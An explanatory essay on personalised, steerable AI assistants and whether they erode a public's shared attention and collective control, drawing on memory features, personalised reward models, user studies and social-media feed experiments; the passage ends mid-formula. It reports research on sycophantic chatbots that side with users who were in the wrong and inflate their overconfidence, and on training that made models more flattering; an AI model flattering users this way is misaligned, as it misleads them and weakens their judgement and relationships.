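# Individually steerable AI assistants and collective coordination

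## Steerable assistants and the argument that they divide the public

An individually steerable assistant is an AI system that each user can tune to their own values, priorities and style. Today's best-known assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and produce new text. Two people who ask such an assistant the same question can get different answers because they have given it different instructions or have different histories of using it. The promise to users is more personal control, meaning the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. In an address quoted in CrimeReads' *Cate Holahan on AI Safety and the Personalized Nightmares of Our Future*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of everyone having a personal superintelligence that helps them achieve their goals.

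The objection is that a thousand people may each get better help from steerable assistants and yet, as a group, notice fewer of the same problems, know less about what the others know, and start fewer things together. It builds on the earlier idea of the filter bubble, an information environment that an algorithm has narrowed to fit one person's past behaviour or tastes. But an assistant also writes the answer, rather than only selecting from what other people have published.

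### How a user steers an assistant

The simplest way to steer an assistant is to write instructions. ChatGPT has a field for custom instructions, which OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* defines as direct guidance on what the system should take into account and how it should respond. A user might write "keep answers short", or "I farm dairy cattle and care more about soil than yield". The text goes to the model as part of its input, and the model stays the same for everyone. In their survey of the field, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) class this as prompting. It takes few resources, though they warn that a bare demographic description can lead a model to produce a caricature.

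Users have less to write when an assistant has memory. In April 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of saved memories, which relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later the company added a background process that goes through past chats, and in 2026 it announced a much more capable version in *Dreaming*. The new version revises its entries as time passes, so an upcoming trip is later recorded as a past one. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* includes an everyday example, in which someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may get suggestions that reflect this when they next ask what to have for lunch. This kind of personalisation commonly uses retrieval, in which software searches stored material about the user, picks out what seems relevant to the present question, and adds it to the prompt. Ziems and colleagues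 point out that retrieval works poorly for new users, who have little stored material to search, and that keyword searches can miss what a person needs.

A memory that software compiles from old conversations is already an inferred profile, since the user didn't write it. ChatGPT's memory can also draw on stored files and on connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary of it, correct it, delete parts or switch memory off, but they can't see all of it. OpenAI states that the summary may omit details, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that shaped it. The profile can also change the wording of web searches, and so affect what material the assistant finds before it starts writing.

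OpenAI's own demonstration gives an idea of how much memory of a user can change an assistant's answers. A user asks for a plan for a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, the assistant suggests Marina Bay, Chinatown and the food halls, with a resort island as an option. With a memory that the user likes wildlife photography and quiet dinners, it suggests a bird park and a night safari and advises skipping the island. OpenAI chose this example to sell a product, and it is only about tourism, but the answers differ in much more than tone. The system is still far from perfect at following users' preferences. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures, in which adherence rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026.

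The most ambitious method trains a model on one person's feedback. Developers already train assistants with reward models, which score candidate answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and ordinarily they pool the judgements of many people. A personalised reward model learns from the choices of one. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write the idea compactly. A user *u* has a list of stances, *p*, each running from −1 (dislikes) to 1 (likes), on features such as technical detail or length. An answer *y*, in a context *c*, has ratings *r* on the same features, and the ratings are the same whoever is reading. Multiplying stance by rating, feature by feature, and adding up gives that user's overall judgement:

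$$R^u(y \mid c) = p^u \cdot r(y \mid c)$$

As an invented example, suppose one answer rates 0.9 for technical detail and 0.8 for length, and a second rates 0.3 and 0.1. A user with stances of 0.8 on detail and −0.5 on length gets the long technical answer, because it scores 0.32 and the other scores 0.19. A user with stances of −0.6 and −0.5 gets the short plain answer, because it scores −0.23 and the other scores −0.94.

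The hard part is learning the stances from very little evidence. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) worked with people who had often made only five to fifteen choices between pairs of answers. Their method has a language model guess why a user preferred one answer, keeps the guesses that best help predict that user's other choices, and turns them into a short description of the person. That description and a few informative examples then guide later predictions. Without further training of the underlying model, the best versions predicted a user's choice about 62% of the time on one collection of conversations and about 58% on another, where chance is 50%. The researchers had deliberately kept only the contested comparisons, and newer models may well do better.

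A click on the better answer doesn't show whether the person liked its content or its presentation, as Ryan and colleagues note. This matters for the argument that steerable assistants divide the public, because if steering changes only length and tone, everyone still gets the same facts. A record of choices also doesn't show what someone would endorse on reflection. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a learner who keeps asking for direct answers. A system that follows the learner's behaviour will supply them, while one that follows the learner's aim would offer hints. It therefore helps to distinguish steering, which the user does, from personalisation, which covers any adjustment based on what a system has recorded or inferred about a user, whether or not the user asked for it.

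### The kind of pluralism at issue

Steering addresses a real complaint about language models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that many models lean towards the outlook of people who are male, White, American, liberal and wealthy, and that a model fixed in one outlook is of little use to anyone who doesn't share it. The paper sets out three ways a model could serve people who disagree. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would give it.

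The Overton design gives every user the same spread of views. Under the distributional design, answers vary by chance, regardless of who asks. Only steerable pluralism ties the answer to the person, and Sorensen and colleagues name customisation as an important use of it. In their survey, Guan and colleagues illustrate the result with made-up users who ask what happens after death. One prefers an account of how brain activity and organ functions cease, and another prefers scripture and the assurance of eternal life. Guan and colleagues present this as a service to both, within limits of honesty and harmlessness that apply to everyone, and each user would understandably be pleased. The example also illustrates content divergence, the degree to which different users receive different facts, sources, emphases or advice on the same question.

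*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter test for steerable pluralism, requiring the output to reflect the chosen perspective faithfully and not just to change. But unfaithful steering might be worse for the public than faithful steering, because an assistant that gives each user a stereotype of their group's opinions makes answers differ more between groups without giving anyone more control.

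### Four premises

In *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, an opinion essay in Scientific American, biology professors Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu imagine an Ohio State football fan whose articles and podcasts are generated by a machine for that fan alone. Eventually the fan's picture of the sport matches nobody else's, even among other Ohio State fans. They argue that the same thing in politics would make good collective decisions impossible "because we will have no shared understanding of the world". They also expect companies to use such systems for advertising, but they consider the private bubble the best case, in which designers serve only the user. The essay therefore closely matches the argument here, though it contains no measurements.

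Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Steered assistants give different users different facts, priorities and advice.
2. People rely on these assistants enough for the differences to matter.
3. As a result, people attend to fewer issues jointly, know less about what others know, and begin fewer joint actions.
4. A population in this state steers its institutions less, however well each member steers an assistant.

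Researchers can test the first premise fairly directly by putting the same question to assistants with different user profiles. The second holds only if people rely on assistants for news, public affairs and decisions that affect others, since heavy use for spreadsheets alone would leave them sharing as much of public life as before. The argument depends most on the third premise, which combines effects that can occur separately. For example, everyone in a town may be following the same scandal while each believes that nobody else cares. The third premise also depends on the baseline. Steered assistants may look like a loss compared with a town where everybody reads one newspaper, but perhaps much less of one compared with a town where everybody already scrolls through a separate feed.

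The fourth premise is nearly true by definition if steering institutions means collective control, which is a group's ability to set, change and reliably achieve shared goals. But people also influence institutions individually, by voting or buying things, and some of that influence would remain even if the public were quite divided.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a closely related but broader argument, that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even "while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work and thought. As AI takes over that work, both reasons weaken, and a loss of influence in one domain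 leads to losses in others, as when economic power is used to gain political influence. Their main mechanism is the replacement of people, and division among people plays a smaller part, so they could be right about disempowerment even if steerable assistants divided nobody.

### A town beside a river

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, a plant upstream is polluting the river, and every resident asks their own steered assistant what to do. A parent of small children gets a comparison of kitchen filters, an angler gets directions to a cleaner lake, and a swimmer with a rash gets the name of a dermatologist. A man who was already thinking of moving gets advice on when to sell his house and what the law obliges him to tell the buyer. The advice is sound and each resident is better off for having asked, but the river stays polluted. A clean-up would need a few hundred residents to test the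 water, press the council and share a lawyer's bill, and none of the 1,000 conversations led anyone to start such an effort.

Part of the obstacle is a coordination problem, in which each person wants to act only if enough others do too. Many residents would go to a public meeting if they expected a full hall, but would stay at home if they expected six people. There is also a free-rider problem, in which each person gains by leaving the contribution to others, though all lose if everyone does. A resident who never gave up an evening to help clean a river still benefits when it is clean. Learning that 300 neighbours are willing to act can solve the coordination problem, but it may do nothing for the free-rider problem, or may even give residents an excuse to stay at home because enough others are already helping.

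Both obstacles are far older than AI, and a town without assistants might have bought filters too. The example counts against steered assistants only if they make things worse. They may do so by improving the private remedies, so that a parent with a good filter has less reason to spend the winter campaigning. They may also leave residents thinking they have different problems. One has a skin complaint, another a falling house price, and a third a spoiled hobby, and they may never find out that these have a single cause. That cause is even less likely to become common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

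Better private remedies cause harm even when assistants give everyone the same content. If the assistants recommended the same filter to all 1,000 residents in the same words, the river would still be dirty. One of the main replies to the argument is that assistants make opinions more alike, since so many people use the same few models. If that is true, it undercuts the first premise, but it would not by itself bring residents to the meeting.

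The other main reply, which directly addresses the town's difficulty, is that assistants could do the coordinating themselves. If the residents allowed it, an assistant could ask 999 others whether their users would turn up on Thursday and report the number, which might fill the hall faster than any noticeboard.

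## Personal control and collective control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them. The goals must be plausibly attainable, and the definition excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise, and successes that rest on luck, such as winning the lottery. Much of the writing on AI and control is about whether people can restrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still get what they want, such as a dependable supply of food, and point out that people can lose this kind of control without any AI gaining it.

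Under this definition, control always belongs to someone and concerns some goal. A resident of the polluted town with a good kitchen filter controls the quality of their tap water, but not of the river.

### What control requires

Chin and colleagues name four things that a person or group needs. One is the ability to set goals and change them as circumstances change. For example, a traveller caught in heavy traffic can save the holiday by booking a later flight. Another is a working control loop, which means sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, intervening, and sensing again to see what the intervention did. A bus company that plans its routes from its own app's data has a faulty loop, because few of its older passengers appear in that data.

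The person or group also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A heating system must be powerful enough for a blizzard, and must measure the temperature often enough to detect one. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If the owner has capped a boiler to save fuel, it will fail in the blizzard even though it is powerful enough.

Lastly, the goals of subsystems must align well enough with the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs its drivers to deliver parcels on time, even if they don't share its ambitions. But if one manager keeps dismissing staff to cut costs and another keeps hiring to raise output, both may be serving the company while undoing each other's work.

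### When the members are in control and the group is not

In this framework, a coordinated group is an entity whose members can also set their own goals, such as a small firm or the whole international system. Most of the cases that Chin and colleagues collect involve organisations that chose to adopt AI. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI system was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and resolving routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for human agents. Service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company resumed hiring people because it had lost capacity it turned out to need. At Starbucks in South Korea, a generative AI tool reportedly helped produce the slogan for a "Tank Day" promotion, which fell on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Seven people took part in approving the campaign, and some reportedly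 signed off without opening the attachments.

Unlike in these cases, the river town's residents have adopted assistants individually, while the town itself has adopted nothing. The town still falls short on all four requirements. Chin and colleagues consider a group to have lost the ability to set goals if it can't come together to choose them. The town's sensing fails because nobody has combined the residents' separate complaints. The town has the money for a lawyer but, like the capped boiler, isn't using what it has. The residents' goals also conflict slightly, since the man selling his house would prefer to keep the pollution out of the newspaper until the sale goes through. Meanwhile, each resident sets a goal, gets good information about it and achieves it.

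A member can also be in control at the group's expense. Chin and colleagues describe a truck driver who achieves his own goal by stealing the load he is supposed to deliver, which keeps the company from achieving its goal. If every driver did the same, they would all be in control, but the company would deliver nothing.

A group can also keep control when individual members lose it. If a delivery driver skids off the road, the driver has lost control of the truck, but the company can send another and still deliver. If a town bans garden hoses in a drought, every gardener loses some control over their lawn, but the town keeps its drinking water, which no gardener could have secured alone.

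The hose ban illustrates a trade-off between capacity and alignment that Chin and colleagues describe. Members with more options have more ways to deal with trouble but also more ways to work against each other, while rules that keep members aligned narrow what each can do. Steering gives each person more options but doesn't by itself bring their goals closer together, so a group whose members have become more capable may need more alignment without having any new source of it. This is only a tendency. Chin and colleagues also observe that managers may get better results by leaving skilled staff more freedom, and residents with good assistants might well write better letters to the council.

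One problem with this definition is that someone who sets only attainable goals and achieves them counts as being in control. A swimmer who gives up on the river and buys a pool pass therefore looks no worse off than one who got the river cleaned. Chin and colleagues could partly answer this with their hierarchy of goals, in which small practical goals serve larger ones and the larger ones serve ideals. If the swimmer's ideal was a town where children can swim in the river, the pool pass doesn't serve it. But people easily give up an ideal when nobody else seems to hold it, and no measure of how well individuals get what they ask for will show that loss.

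### The case for steering

The strongest reason to want steering is that people pursue their goals partly through their assistants, and an assistant trained on everyone's pooled judgements may be aligned with somebody else's goals. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooling produces a model for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of the people who rate answers want directness and 40% want careful caveats, training on the average favours directness, and the 40% keep getting the wrong kind of answer.

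A model that behaves the same way for everyone also fully suits fewer users as more traits are considered. Suppose users split 60 to 40 on each of directness, formality and length, and these preferences are independent. A model set to the majority preference on each trait suits only about 22% of users on all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

Gârbacea draws on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. She concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, because it concerns rankings of separate options and they give continuous scores. She argues more loosely that any way of combining conflicting preferences favours somebody. Current methods favour the Western users who dominate the data, so a model asked what a wedding looks like will describe a Western one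 by default. Sorensen and colleagues make a similar complaint.

A model that adapts to its user can give a doctor and a patient different but correct accounts of the same diagnosis. Gârbacea reports that personalised models beat non-personalised ones by 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation. She also cites earlier work by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues for the argument from autonomy, that people should define their own values instead of having dominant norms imposed on them. This is a serious argument about control, because a person whose assistant already works towards the right goal has more control than one who has to override its defaults at every question.

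Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. That may be right for each user considered separately, but it leaves out the effects users have on each other. For example, someone who gets a good water filter for their kitchen may stop campaigning for a cleaner river. Gârbacea accepts that filter bubbles and manipulation are risks, and thinks developers can manage them by keeping some safety limits the same for everyone.

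### What users preferred in PRISM-X

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people gain from a model fitted to them personally. In an earlier study, 1,500 participants from 75 countries had rated thousands of AI answers and described how they wanted an AI system to behave. Two years later, 530 of them compared four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model from Meta. Another received a description of the user in its prompt, which is how commercial assistants typically personalise. The researchers had trained the other two further, one on the pooled judgements of the whole earlier group and the other on each person's own judgements.

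The individual training gives each user a short learned code. The system holds a bank of shared components, *V*, and a set of weights, *w*, for each user *i*, and combines them:

$$e_i = V \cdot w_i$$

The software places the code *e* in front of the user's question. Training adjusts the components, the weights, and the model together to make answers the user preferred more likely relative to those the user rejected. Since all users share the same components, one user's ratings can also improve the system's answers to others.

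Participants talked to all four models side by side about a topic of their choice, a topic that reflected their values, a controversial issue, and their emotional wellbeing. They then ranked and rated the models and said how much they would pay for each. They preferred both of the specially trained models to the ordinary one and to the one given the description in its prompt. But the model trained on a participant's own judgements did only slightly better than the model trained on everyone's.

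That result is a problem for the case against pooling, since pooled feedback from a diverse population delivered most of the benefit. Kirk and colleagues suggest this is likely because people's questions reveal something about their tastes. A model can personalise a little without knowing who is asking, by learning what people who ask a certain kind of question tend to like. The personal data were also two years old and the trained models were small, so a current system with fresh data might show a larger gap.

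As a side effect, the extra training made both models wordier, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user's views. Kirk and colleagues note that people reward these traits in short evaluations, regardless of the long-term effects on them. People's preference for one model over another is therefore weak evidence that the preferred model gives them more control.

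### Whose wishes an assistant follows

Participants in PRISM-X were more favourable to models learning about them by asking, such as having users rate answers or state preferences, than by inferring from demographics, old chats or a psychological profile. The definition of control supports their view, since users set a goal when they write an instruction but not when software infers their tastes from old conversations. Inference can still be useful, but any control it adds depends partly on the software happening to guess right.

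Even a setting the user chose can serve a passing wish over a considered value, as with the learner who keeps asking for direct answers. Gârbacea wants assistants to keep learning from behaviour, such as how a user edits a text or how a conversation flows, and sees the main difficulty as separating stable preferences from momentary noise. But a person may regret even a stable preference. Someone might want reassurance every evening for years and wish all along that they needed it less. Chin and colleagues point out that when a person's goals drift under the influence of AI, the new goals can feel authentic, which makes the drift hard for the user to detect.

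The user's settings also work only within limits set by the developer. A user can ask for blunt answers or for advice that takes a religion seriously, but the developer decides what the memory can store and which requests the assistant refuses. These limits hardly matter for most everyday goals, but they matter more if the user wants something that the developer has a commercial reason to discourage, such as using the assistant less.

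Control has to be reliable, but developers can change or withdraw an assistant. Chin and colleagues cite experiments in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. The assistant may well have helped them while they had it, but it seems to have left them less able to solve problems on their own.

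### Five days with a personalised adviser

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, comes closer than PRISM-X to testing what personalisation does to people, since it followed them over several days. Participants were randomly assigned to one of three chatbots and talked with it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic, such as boundaries or how people show affection. The control chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier sessions. The survey chatbot received a description of the person that another model had written from a long questionnaire about their life, personality and hobbies. In total, 992 people completed all five days and passed the attention checks.

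The table gives the main differences from the control group, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a difference so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| How personalised the chatbot seemed | 0.67* | 0.79* |
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17* | 0.10 |
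| Self-reported disclosure | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Regret about sharing or decisions | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| General self-efficacy | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Willingness to take advice, first day | −0.35* | −0.41* |
| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | −0.23* | −0.16* |

Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it made little difference to most of what Akbulut and colleagues measured. People felt closer to the chatbot over the days and found it more competent and useful, but this happened at about the same rate in all three groups. Personalisation also didn't change how creepy, friendly or appropriate they found it. The measure closest to personal control was general self-efficacy, a person's sense of being able to cope and get things done, and it did not change. The trial therefore doesn't support the expectation that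 personalisation makes people feel more capable, though participants could have become more effective without feeling so.

The exceptions are small and some are puzzling. On the first day both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it presumptuous for a chatbot to know about them so early. But the memory chatbot had no memories yet and differed from the control only in its instructions, so the wording of those instructions is a more likely cause, at least for that group. Willingness to take advice rose in every group afterwards, and fastest in the survey group. People with the memory chatbot accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions in a task about unusual uses for a household object. They also came to reveal more pieces of personal information as the days passed, although they didn't report more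 intimate conversations.

The asterisked results in the table are exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons they made. Only one difference between the groups survived that correction. After the five days, people in the survey group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people in the control group, by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. There was weaker evidence of the same difference for asking friends. Comfort with asking other people fell in the control and memory groups, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show that chatbots caused the fall. Still, the chatbot with the fullest profile of its user did best on this measure, which is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that personal assistants will stop people from turning to each other.

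The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 of a standard deviation, so these results don't rule out smaller effects. They told the chatbots to use only what participants had stated, so the trial didn't test inferred profiles. All the conversations were about relationships, so it would take a different trial to find out whether a personalised adviser changes how people vote, what they read or which campaigns they join.

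### Assistants that agree

Sycophancy has a clearer effect on users than personalisation does. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked only cases where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, yet the models took the writer's side in 51% of them on average.

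The researchers then tested how this affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants read an imaginary dispute and an AI answer to it. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up either to side with them or not. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot sided with them rated themselves about one point more in the right (25% higher) and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (10% lower). With the imaginary disputes, the differences were larger, at 62% and 28%. The effects held across personality types and attitudes to AI, so they aren't just due to naive users.

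An exploratory analysis suggests this may be because the agreeable answers mentioned the other person less often and included less about their perspective. Participants still rated these answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. The journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, extends the work to three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion. Participants reported their intentions, but nobody checked whether they later apologised.

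On political questions the evidence is newer and less settled. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. They concluded that sycophantic chatbots risk making people's attitudes more extreme and overconfident, partly because people enjoy such chatbots and partly because they often fail to recognise the flattery. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed the chatbots because of the validation, and the study was still an unreviewed preprint when the article appeared. Overconfidence undermines personal control because it damages the sensing part of the loop. A person who misjudges the strength of their case will choose goals and methods that don't work.

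The chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment had no stored user profiles and either agreed or didn't agree with whoever was typing, so the effect doesn't depend on steering. But agreeable chatbots do give people different accounts of the same event. If two neighbours argue over a fence and each consults an agreeable assistant, each may become more certain of being right and less willing to talk to the other. Both would then have what they asked for but be less able to settle the dispute together.

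Steering could in principle correct this, because either neighbour could tell the assistant to argue the other side. But participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot that took their side, which suggests that many users wouldn't want to do this.

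## What research on filter bubbles found

Long before AI assistants, people worried that others would use control over their information to hear mainly what they already believed. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, looked forward to software that would read every newspaper and newswire and assemble an edition for a single reader, which he called the Daily Me.

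The legal scholar Cass Sunstein saw the Daily Me as a warning. In *Republic.com* (2001) and two later versions of the book, he made two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that people who hear only agreement become more extreme. In 2005 Sunstein and two colleagues tested this in Colorado with about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups, each drawn from one city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Afterward, the Boulder groups were generally more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and members of each group disagreed with each other less than before.

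Sunstein also claims that a diverse society needs shared experiences. General-interest newspapers and broadcasters gave strangers something to talk about and some idea of which problems they had in common. People can lose this without becoming extreme. Someone who reads only gardening news may have mild political views and still never learn that the neighbours are worried about the river. The case against steerable assistants rests mostly on the claim about shared experiences, but most later research tested the claim about extremes.

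Eli Pariser, an internet activist, put more of the blame on software. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described asking two friends to search Google for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill. One got investment information and the other got news of the spill. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates his worry that each person is alone in a bubble they can't see and never chose to enter.

An echo chamber differs from a filter bubble because people create it themselves by choosing company that agrees with them. A steerable assistant can produce either, depending on whether the user asked for a narrower range of views.

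### What people see online

Facebook researchers Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic separated the effect of the algorithm from the effect of people's choices in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015). They studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. Only 24% of the political news shared by liberals' friends came from the other side, compared with about 45% if liberals had got their news from random users. For conservatives the figures were 35% and 40%. Facebook's ranking then reduced news from the other side by a further 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives, and users' own clicks reduced it by 6% and 17%. Liberals' choice of friends therefore narrowed their news far more than the algorithm did. People who state their politics on Facebook are a small minority, though, and may not be typical.

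Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao studied the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read news online in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (2016). Articles that people reached through social media or search engines differed more in slant from one reader to the next than articles they reached by going directly to a news site. But social media and search also brought individual readers more material from the side they liked less. Both had a limited effect overall because people mostly read news by going directly to familiar mainstream sites. The result shows that each person's reading can become more varied while different people's reading grows further apart. An assistant that gives every user a balanced answer could therefore still leave users with less in common.

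*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete exposure figures, using data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political content and news each made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

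These are measures of slant, which is a poor indicator of whether people see the same things. Two conservatives might each get 80% of their content from conservative sources without having a single post in common. A liberal and a conservative might both spend a week reading about the same bridge collapse in outlets that blame different people for it. A study of slant would count the two conservatives as similar and the bridge readers as divided, even though the bridge readers are the ones following the same issue.

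### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users from late September to late December 2020. For a randomly chosen half, Facebook moved everything from like-minded sources, including nonpolitical posts, further down the feed. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, and much of what replaced the like-minded content came from sources with no clear leaning.

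The change had no measurable effect on any of eight main outcomes, which included ideological extremity, belief in false claims, and affective polarisation (dislike of people in the opposing party). Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. When users did come across like-minded posts, they were somewhat more likely than the control group to react to them. Meta employees worked on the study, but the academics controlled the analysis and the text, took no money from the company, and had an agreement that Meta couldn't block publication.

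Some critics of Facebook, including the whistleblower Frances Haugen, had suggested returning to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first (Tech Policy Press, *What can we learn from the first studies*). Andrew Guess and colleagues tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the same election in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), summarised by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. A companion trial that reduced reshared posts had no effect on attitudes either, according to an interview with Guess in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Facebook altered its ordinary ranking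 during the chronological trial, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) worked without the platform's help by having 1,256 people install a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which looked for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. After three days with an unchanged feed, some participants had these posts moved far down their feeds for a week, while others had extra ones added.

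In the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the same researchers measured how warmly people felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. The researchers estimate that American partisans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by this much. Almost three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

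The result probably differs from the Facebook one largely because the researchers changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues chose which posts to reduce by who had written them, and uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. Piccardi and colleagues chose by what the posts said, and cut exposure to hostile ones by 91%. They also excluded people with little political content in their feeds, and about a third of the posts their participants saw were political. Seeing posts one agrees with may therefore do less harm than seeing hostile ones, which would count against the simplest form of Sunstein's claim about extremes.

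In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the lack of effects on Facebook. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no effect.

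The likely reason is that people who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists it had shown them, and would still see those accounts' posts after going back to a chronological feed. A trial that only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss effects the algorithm had already had. But only about 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Switching feeds did not affect party loyalty or affective polarisation in either group.

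This experiment is also one of the few that measured which issues people considered important. People who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans tend to stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Republicans and independents seem to have shifted while Democrats barely did, though the sample was too small to be sure. A feed can apparently change which issues people want politicians to address without changing their party loyalty.

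The experiment doesn't show whether the algorithm increased or reduced what people had in common. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the algorithmic one, which suggests that users lost some shared news. But the average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, against about 2,800 in the chronological one. If very popular posts reach more people, a personalised feed might give users more posts in common than a feed limited to the accounts each user follows.

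### What these trials could not detect

The experiments give fairly good evidence that modest changes to a feed, over weeks or months, have small effects on most political attitudes. They provide much less evidence about collective control, because hardly any of them measured what a group needs to act together. For example, two residents of the river town might both strongly support clean water and feel equally warm towards the other party, while only one of them has heard of the plant upstream. A survey of their opinions would not detect this difference in what they know.

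None of the eight main outcomes in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment measured whether participants attended to the same issues as other people, or what they thought others had seen. Gauthier and colleagues asked about priorities, but scored the answers from liberal to conservative rather than by how much people's lists overlapped.

Another problem is that these trials changed very few people's feeds at a time. Nyhan and colleagues changed the feeds of half their participants, or roughly one in 20,000 of Facebook's monthly American users. Nearly everyone those participants knew still had an ordinary feed and could tell them what was in it. The trial therefore measured the effect on a person of changing their feed while everyone else's stays the same.

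A simple formula shows what this leaves out. Let *Y* be the chance that person *i* goes to a public meeting. Let *d* be 1 if an algorithm has dropped local news from that person's feed and 0 if it hasn't, and let *s* be the share of everyone else who has lost it, from 0 to 1:

$$Y_i = a + b\,d_i + c\,s$$

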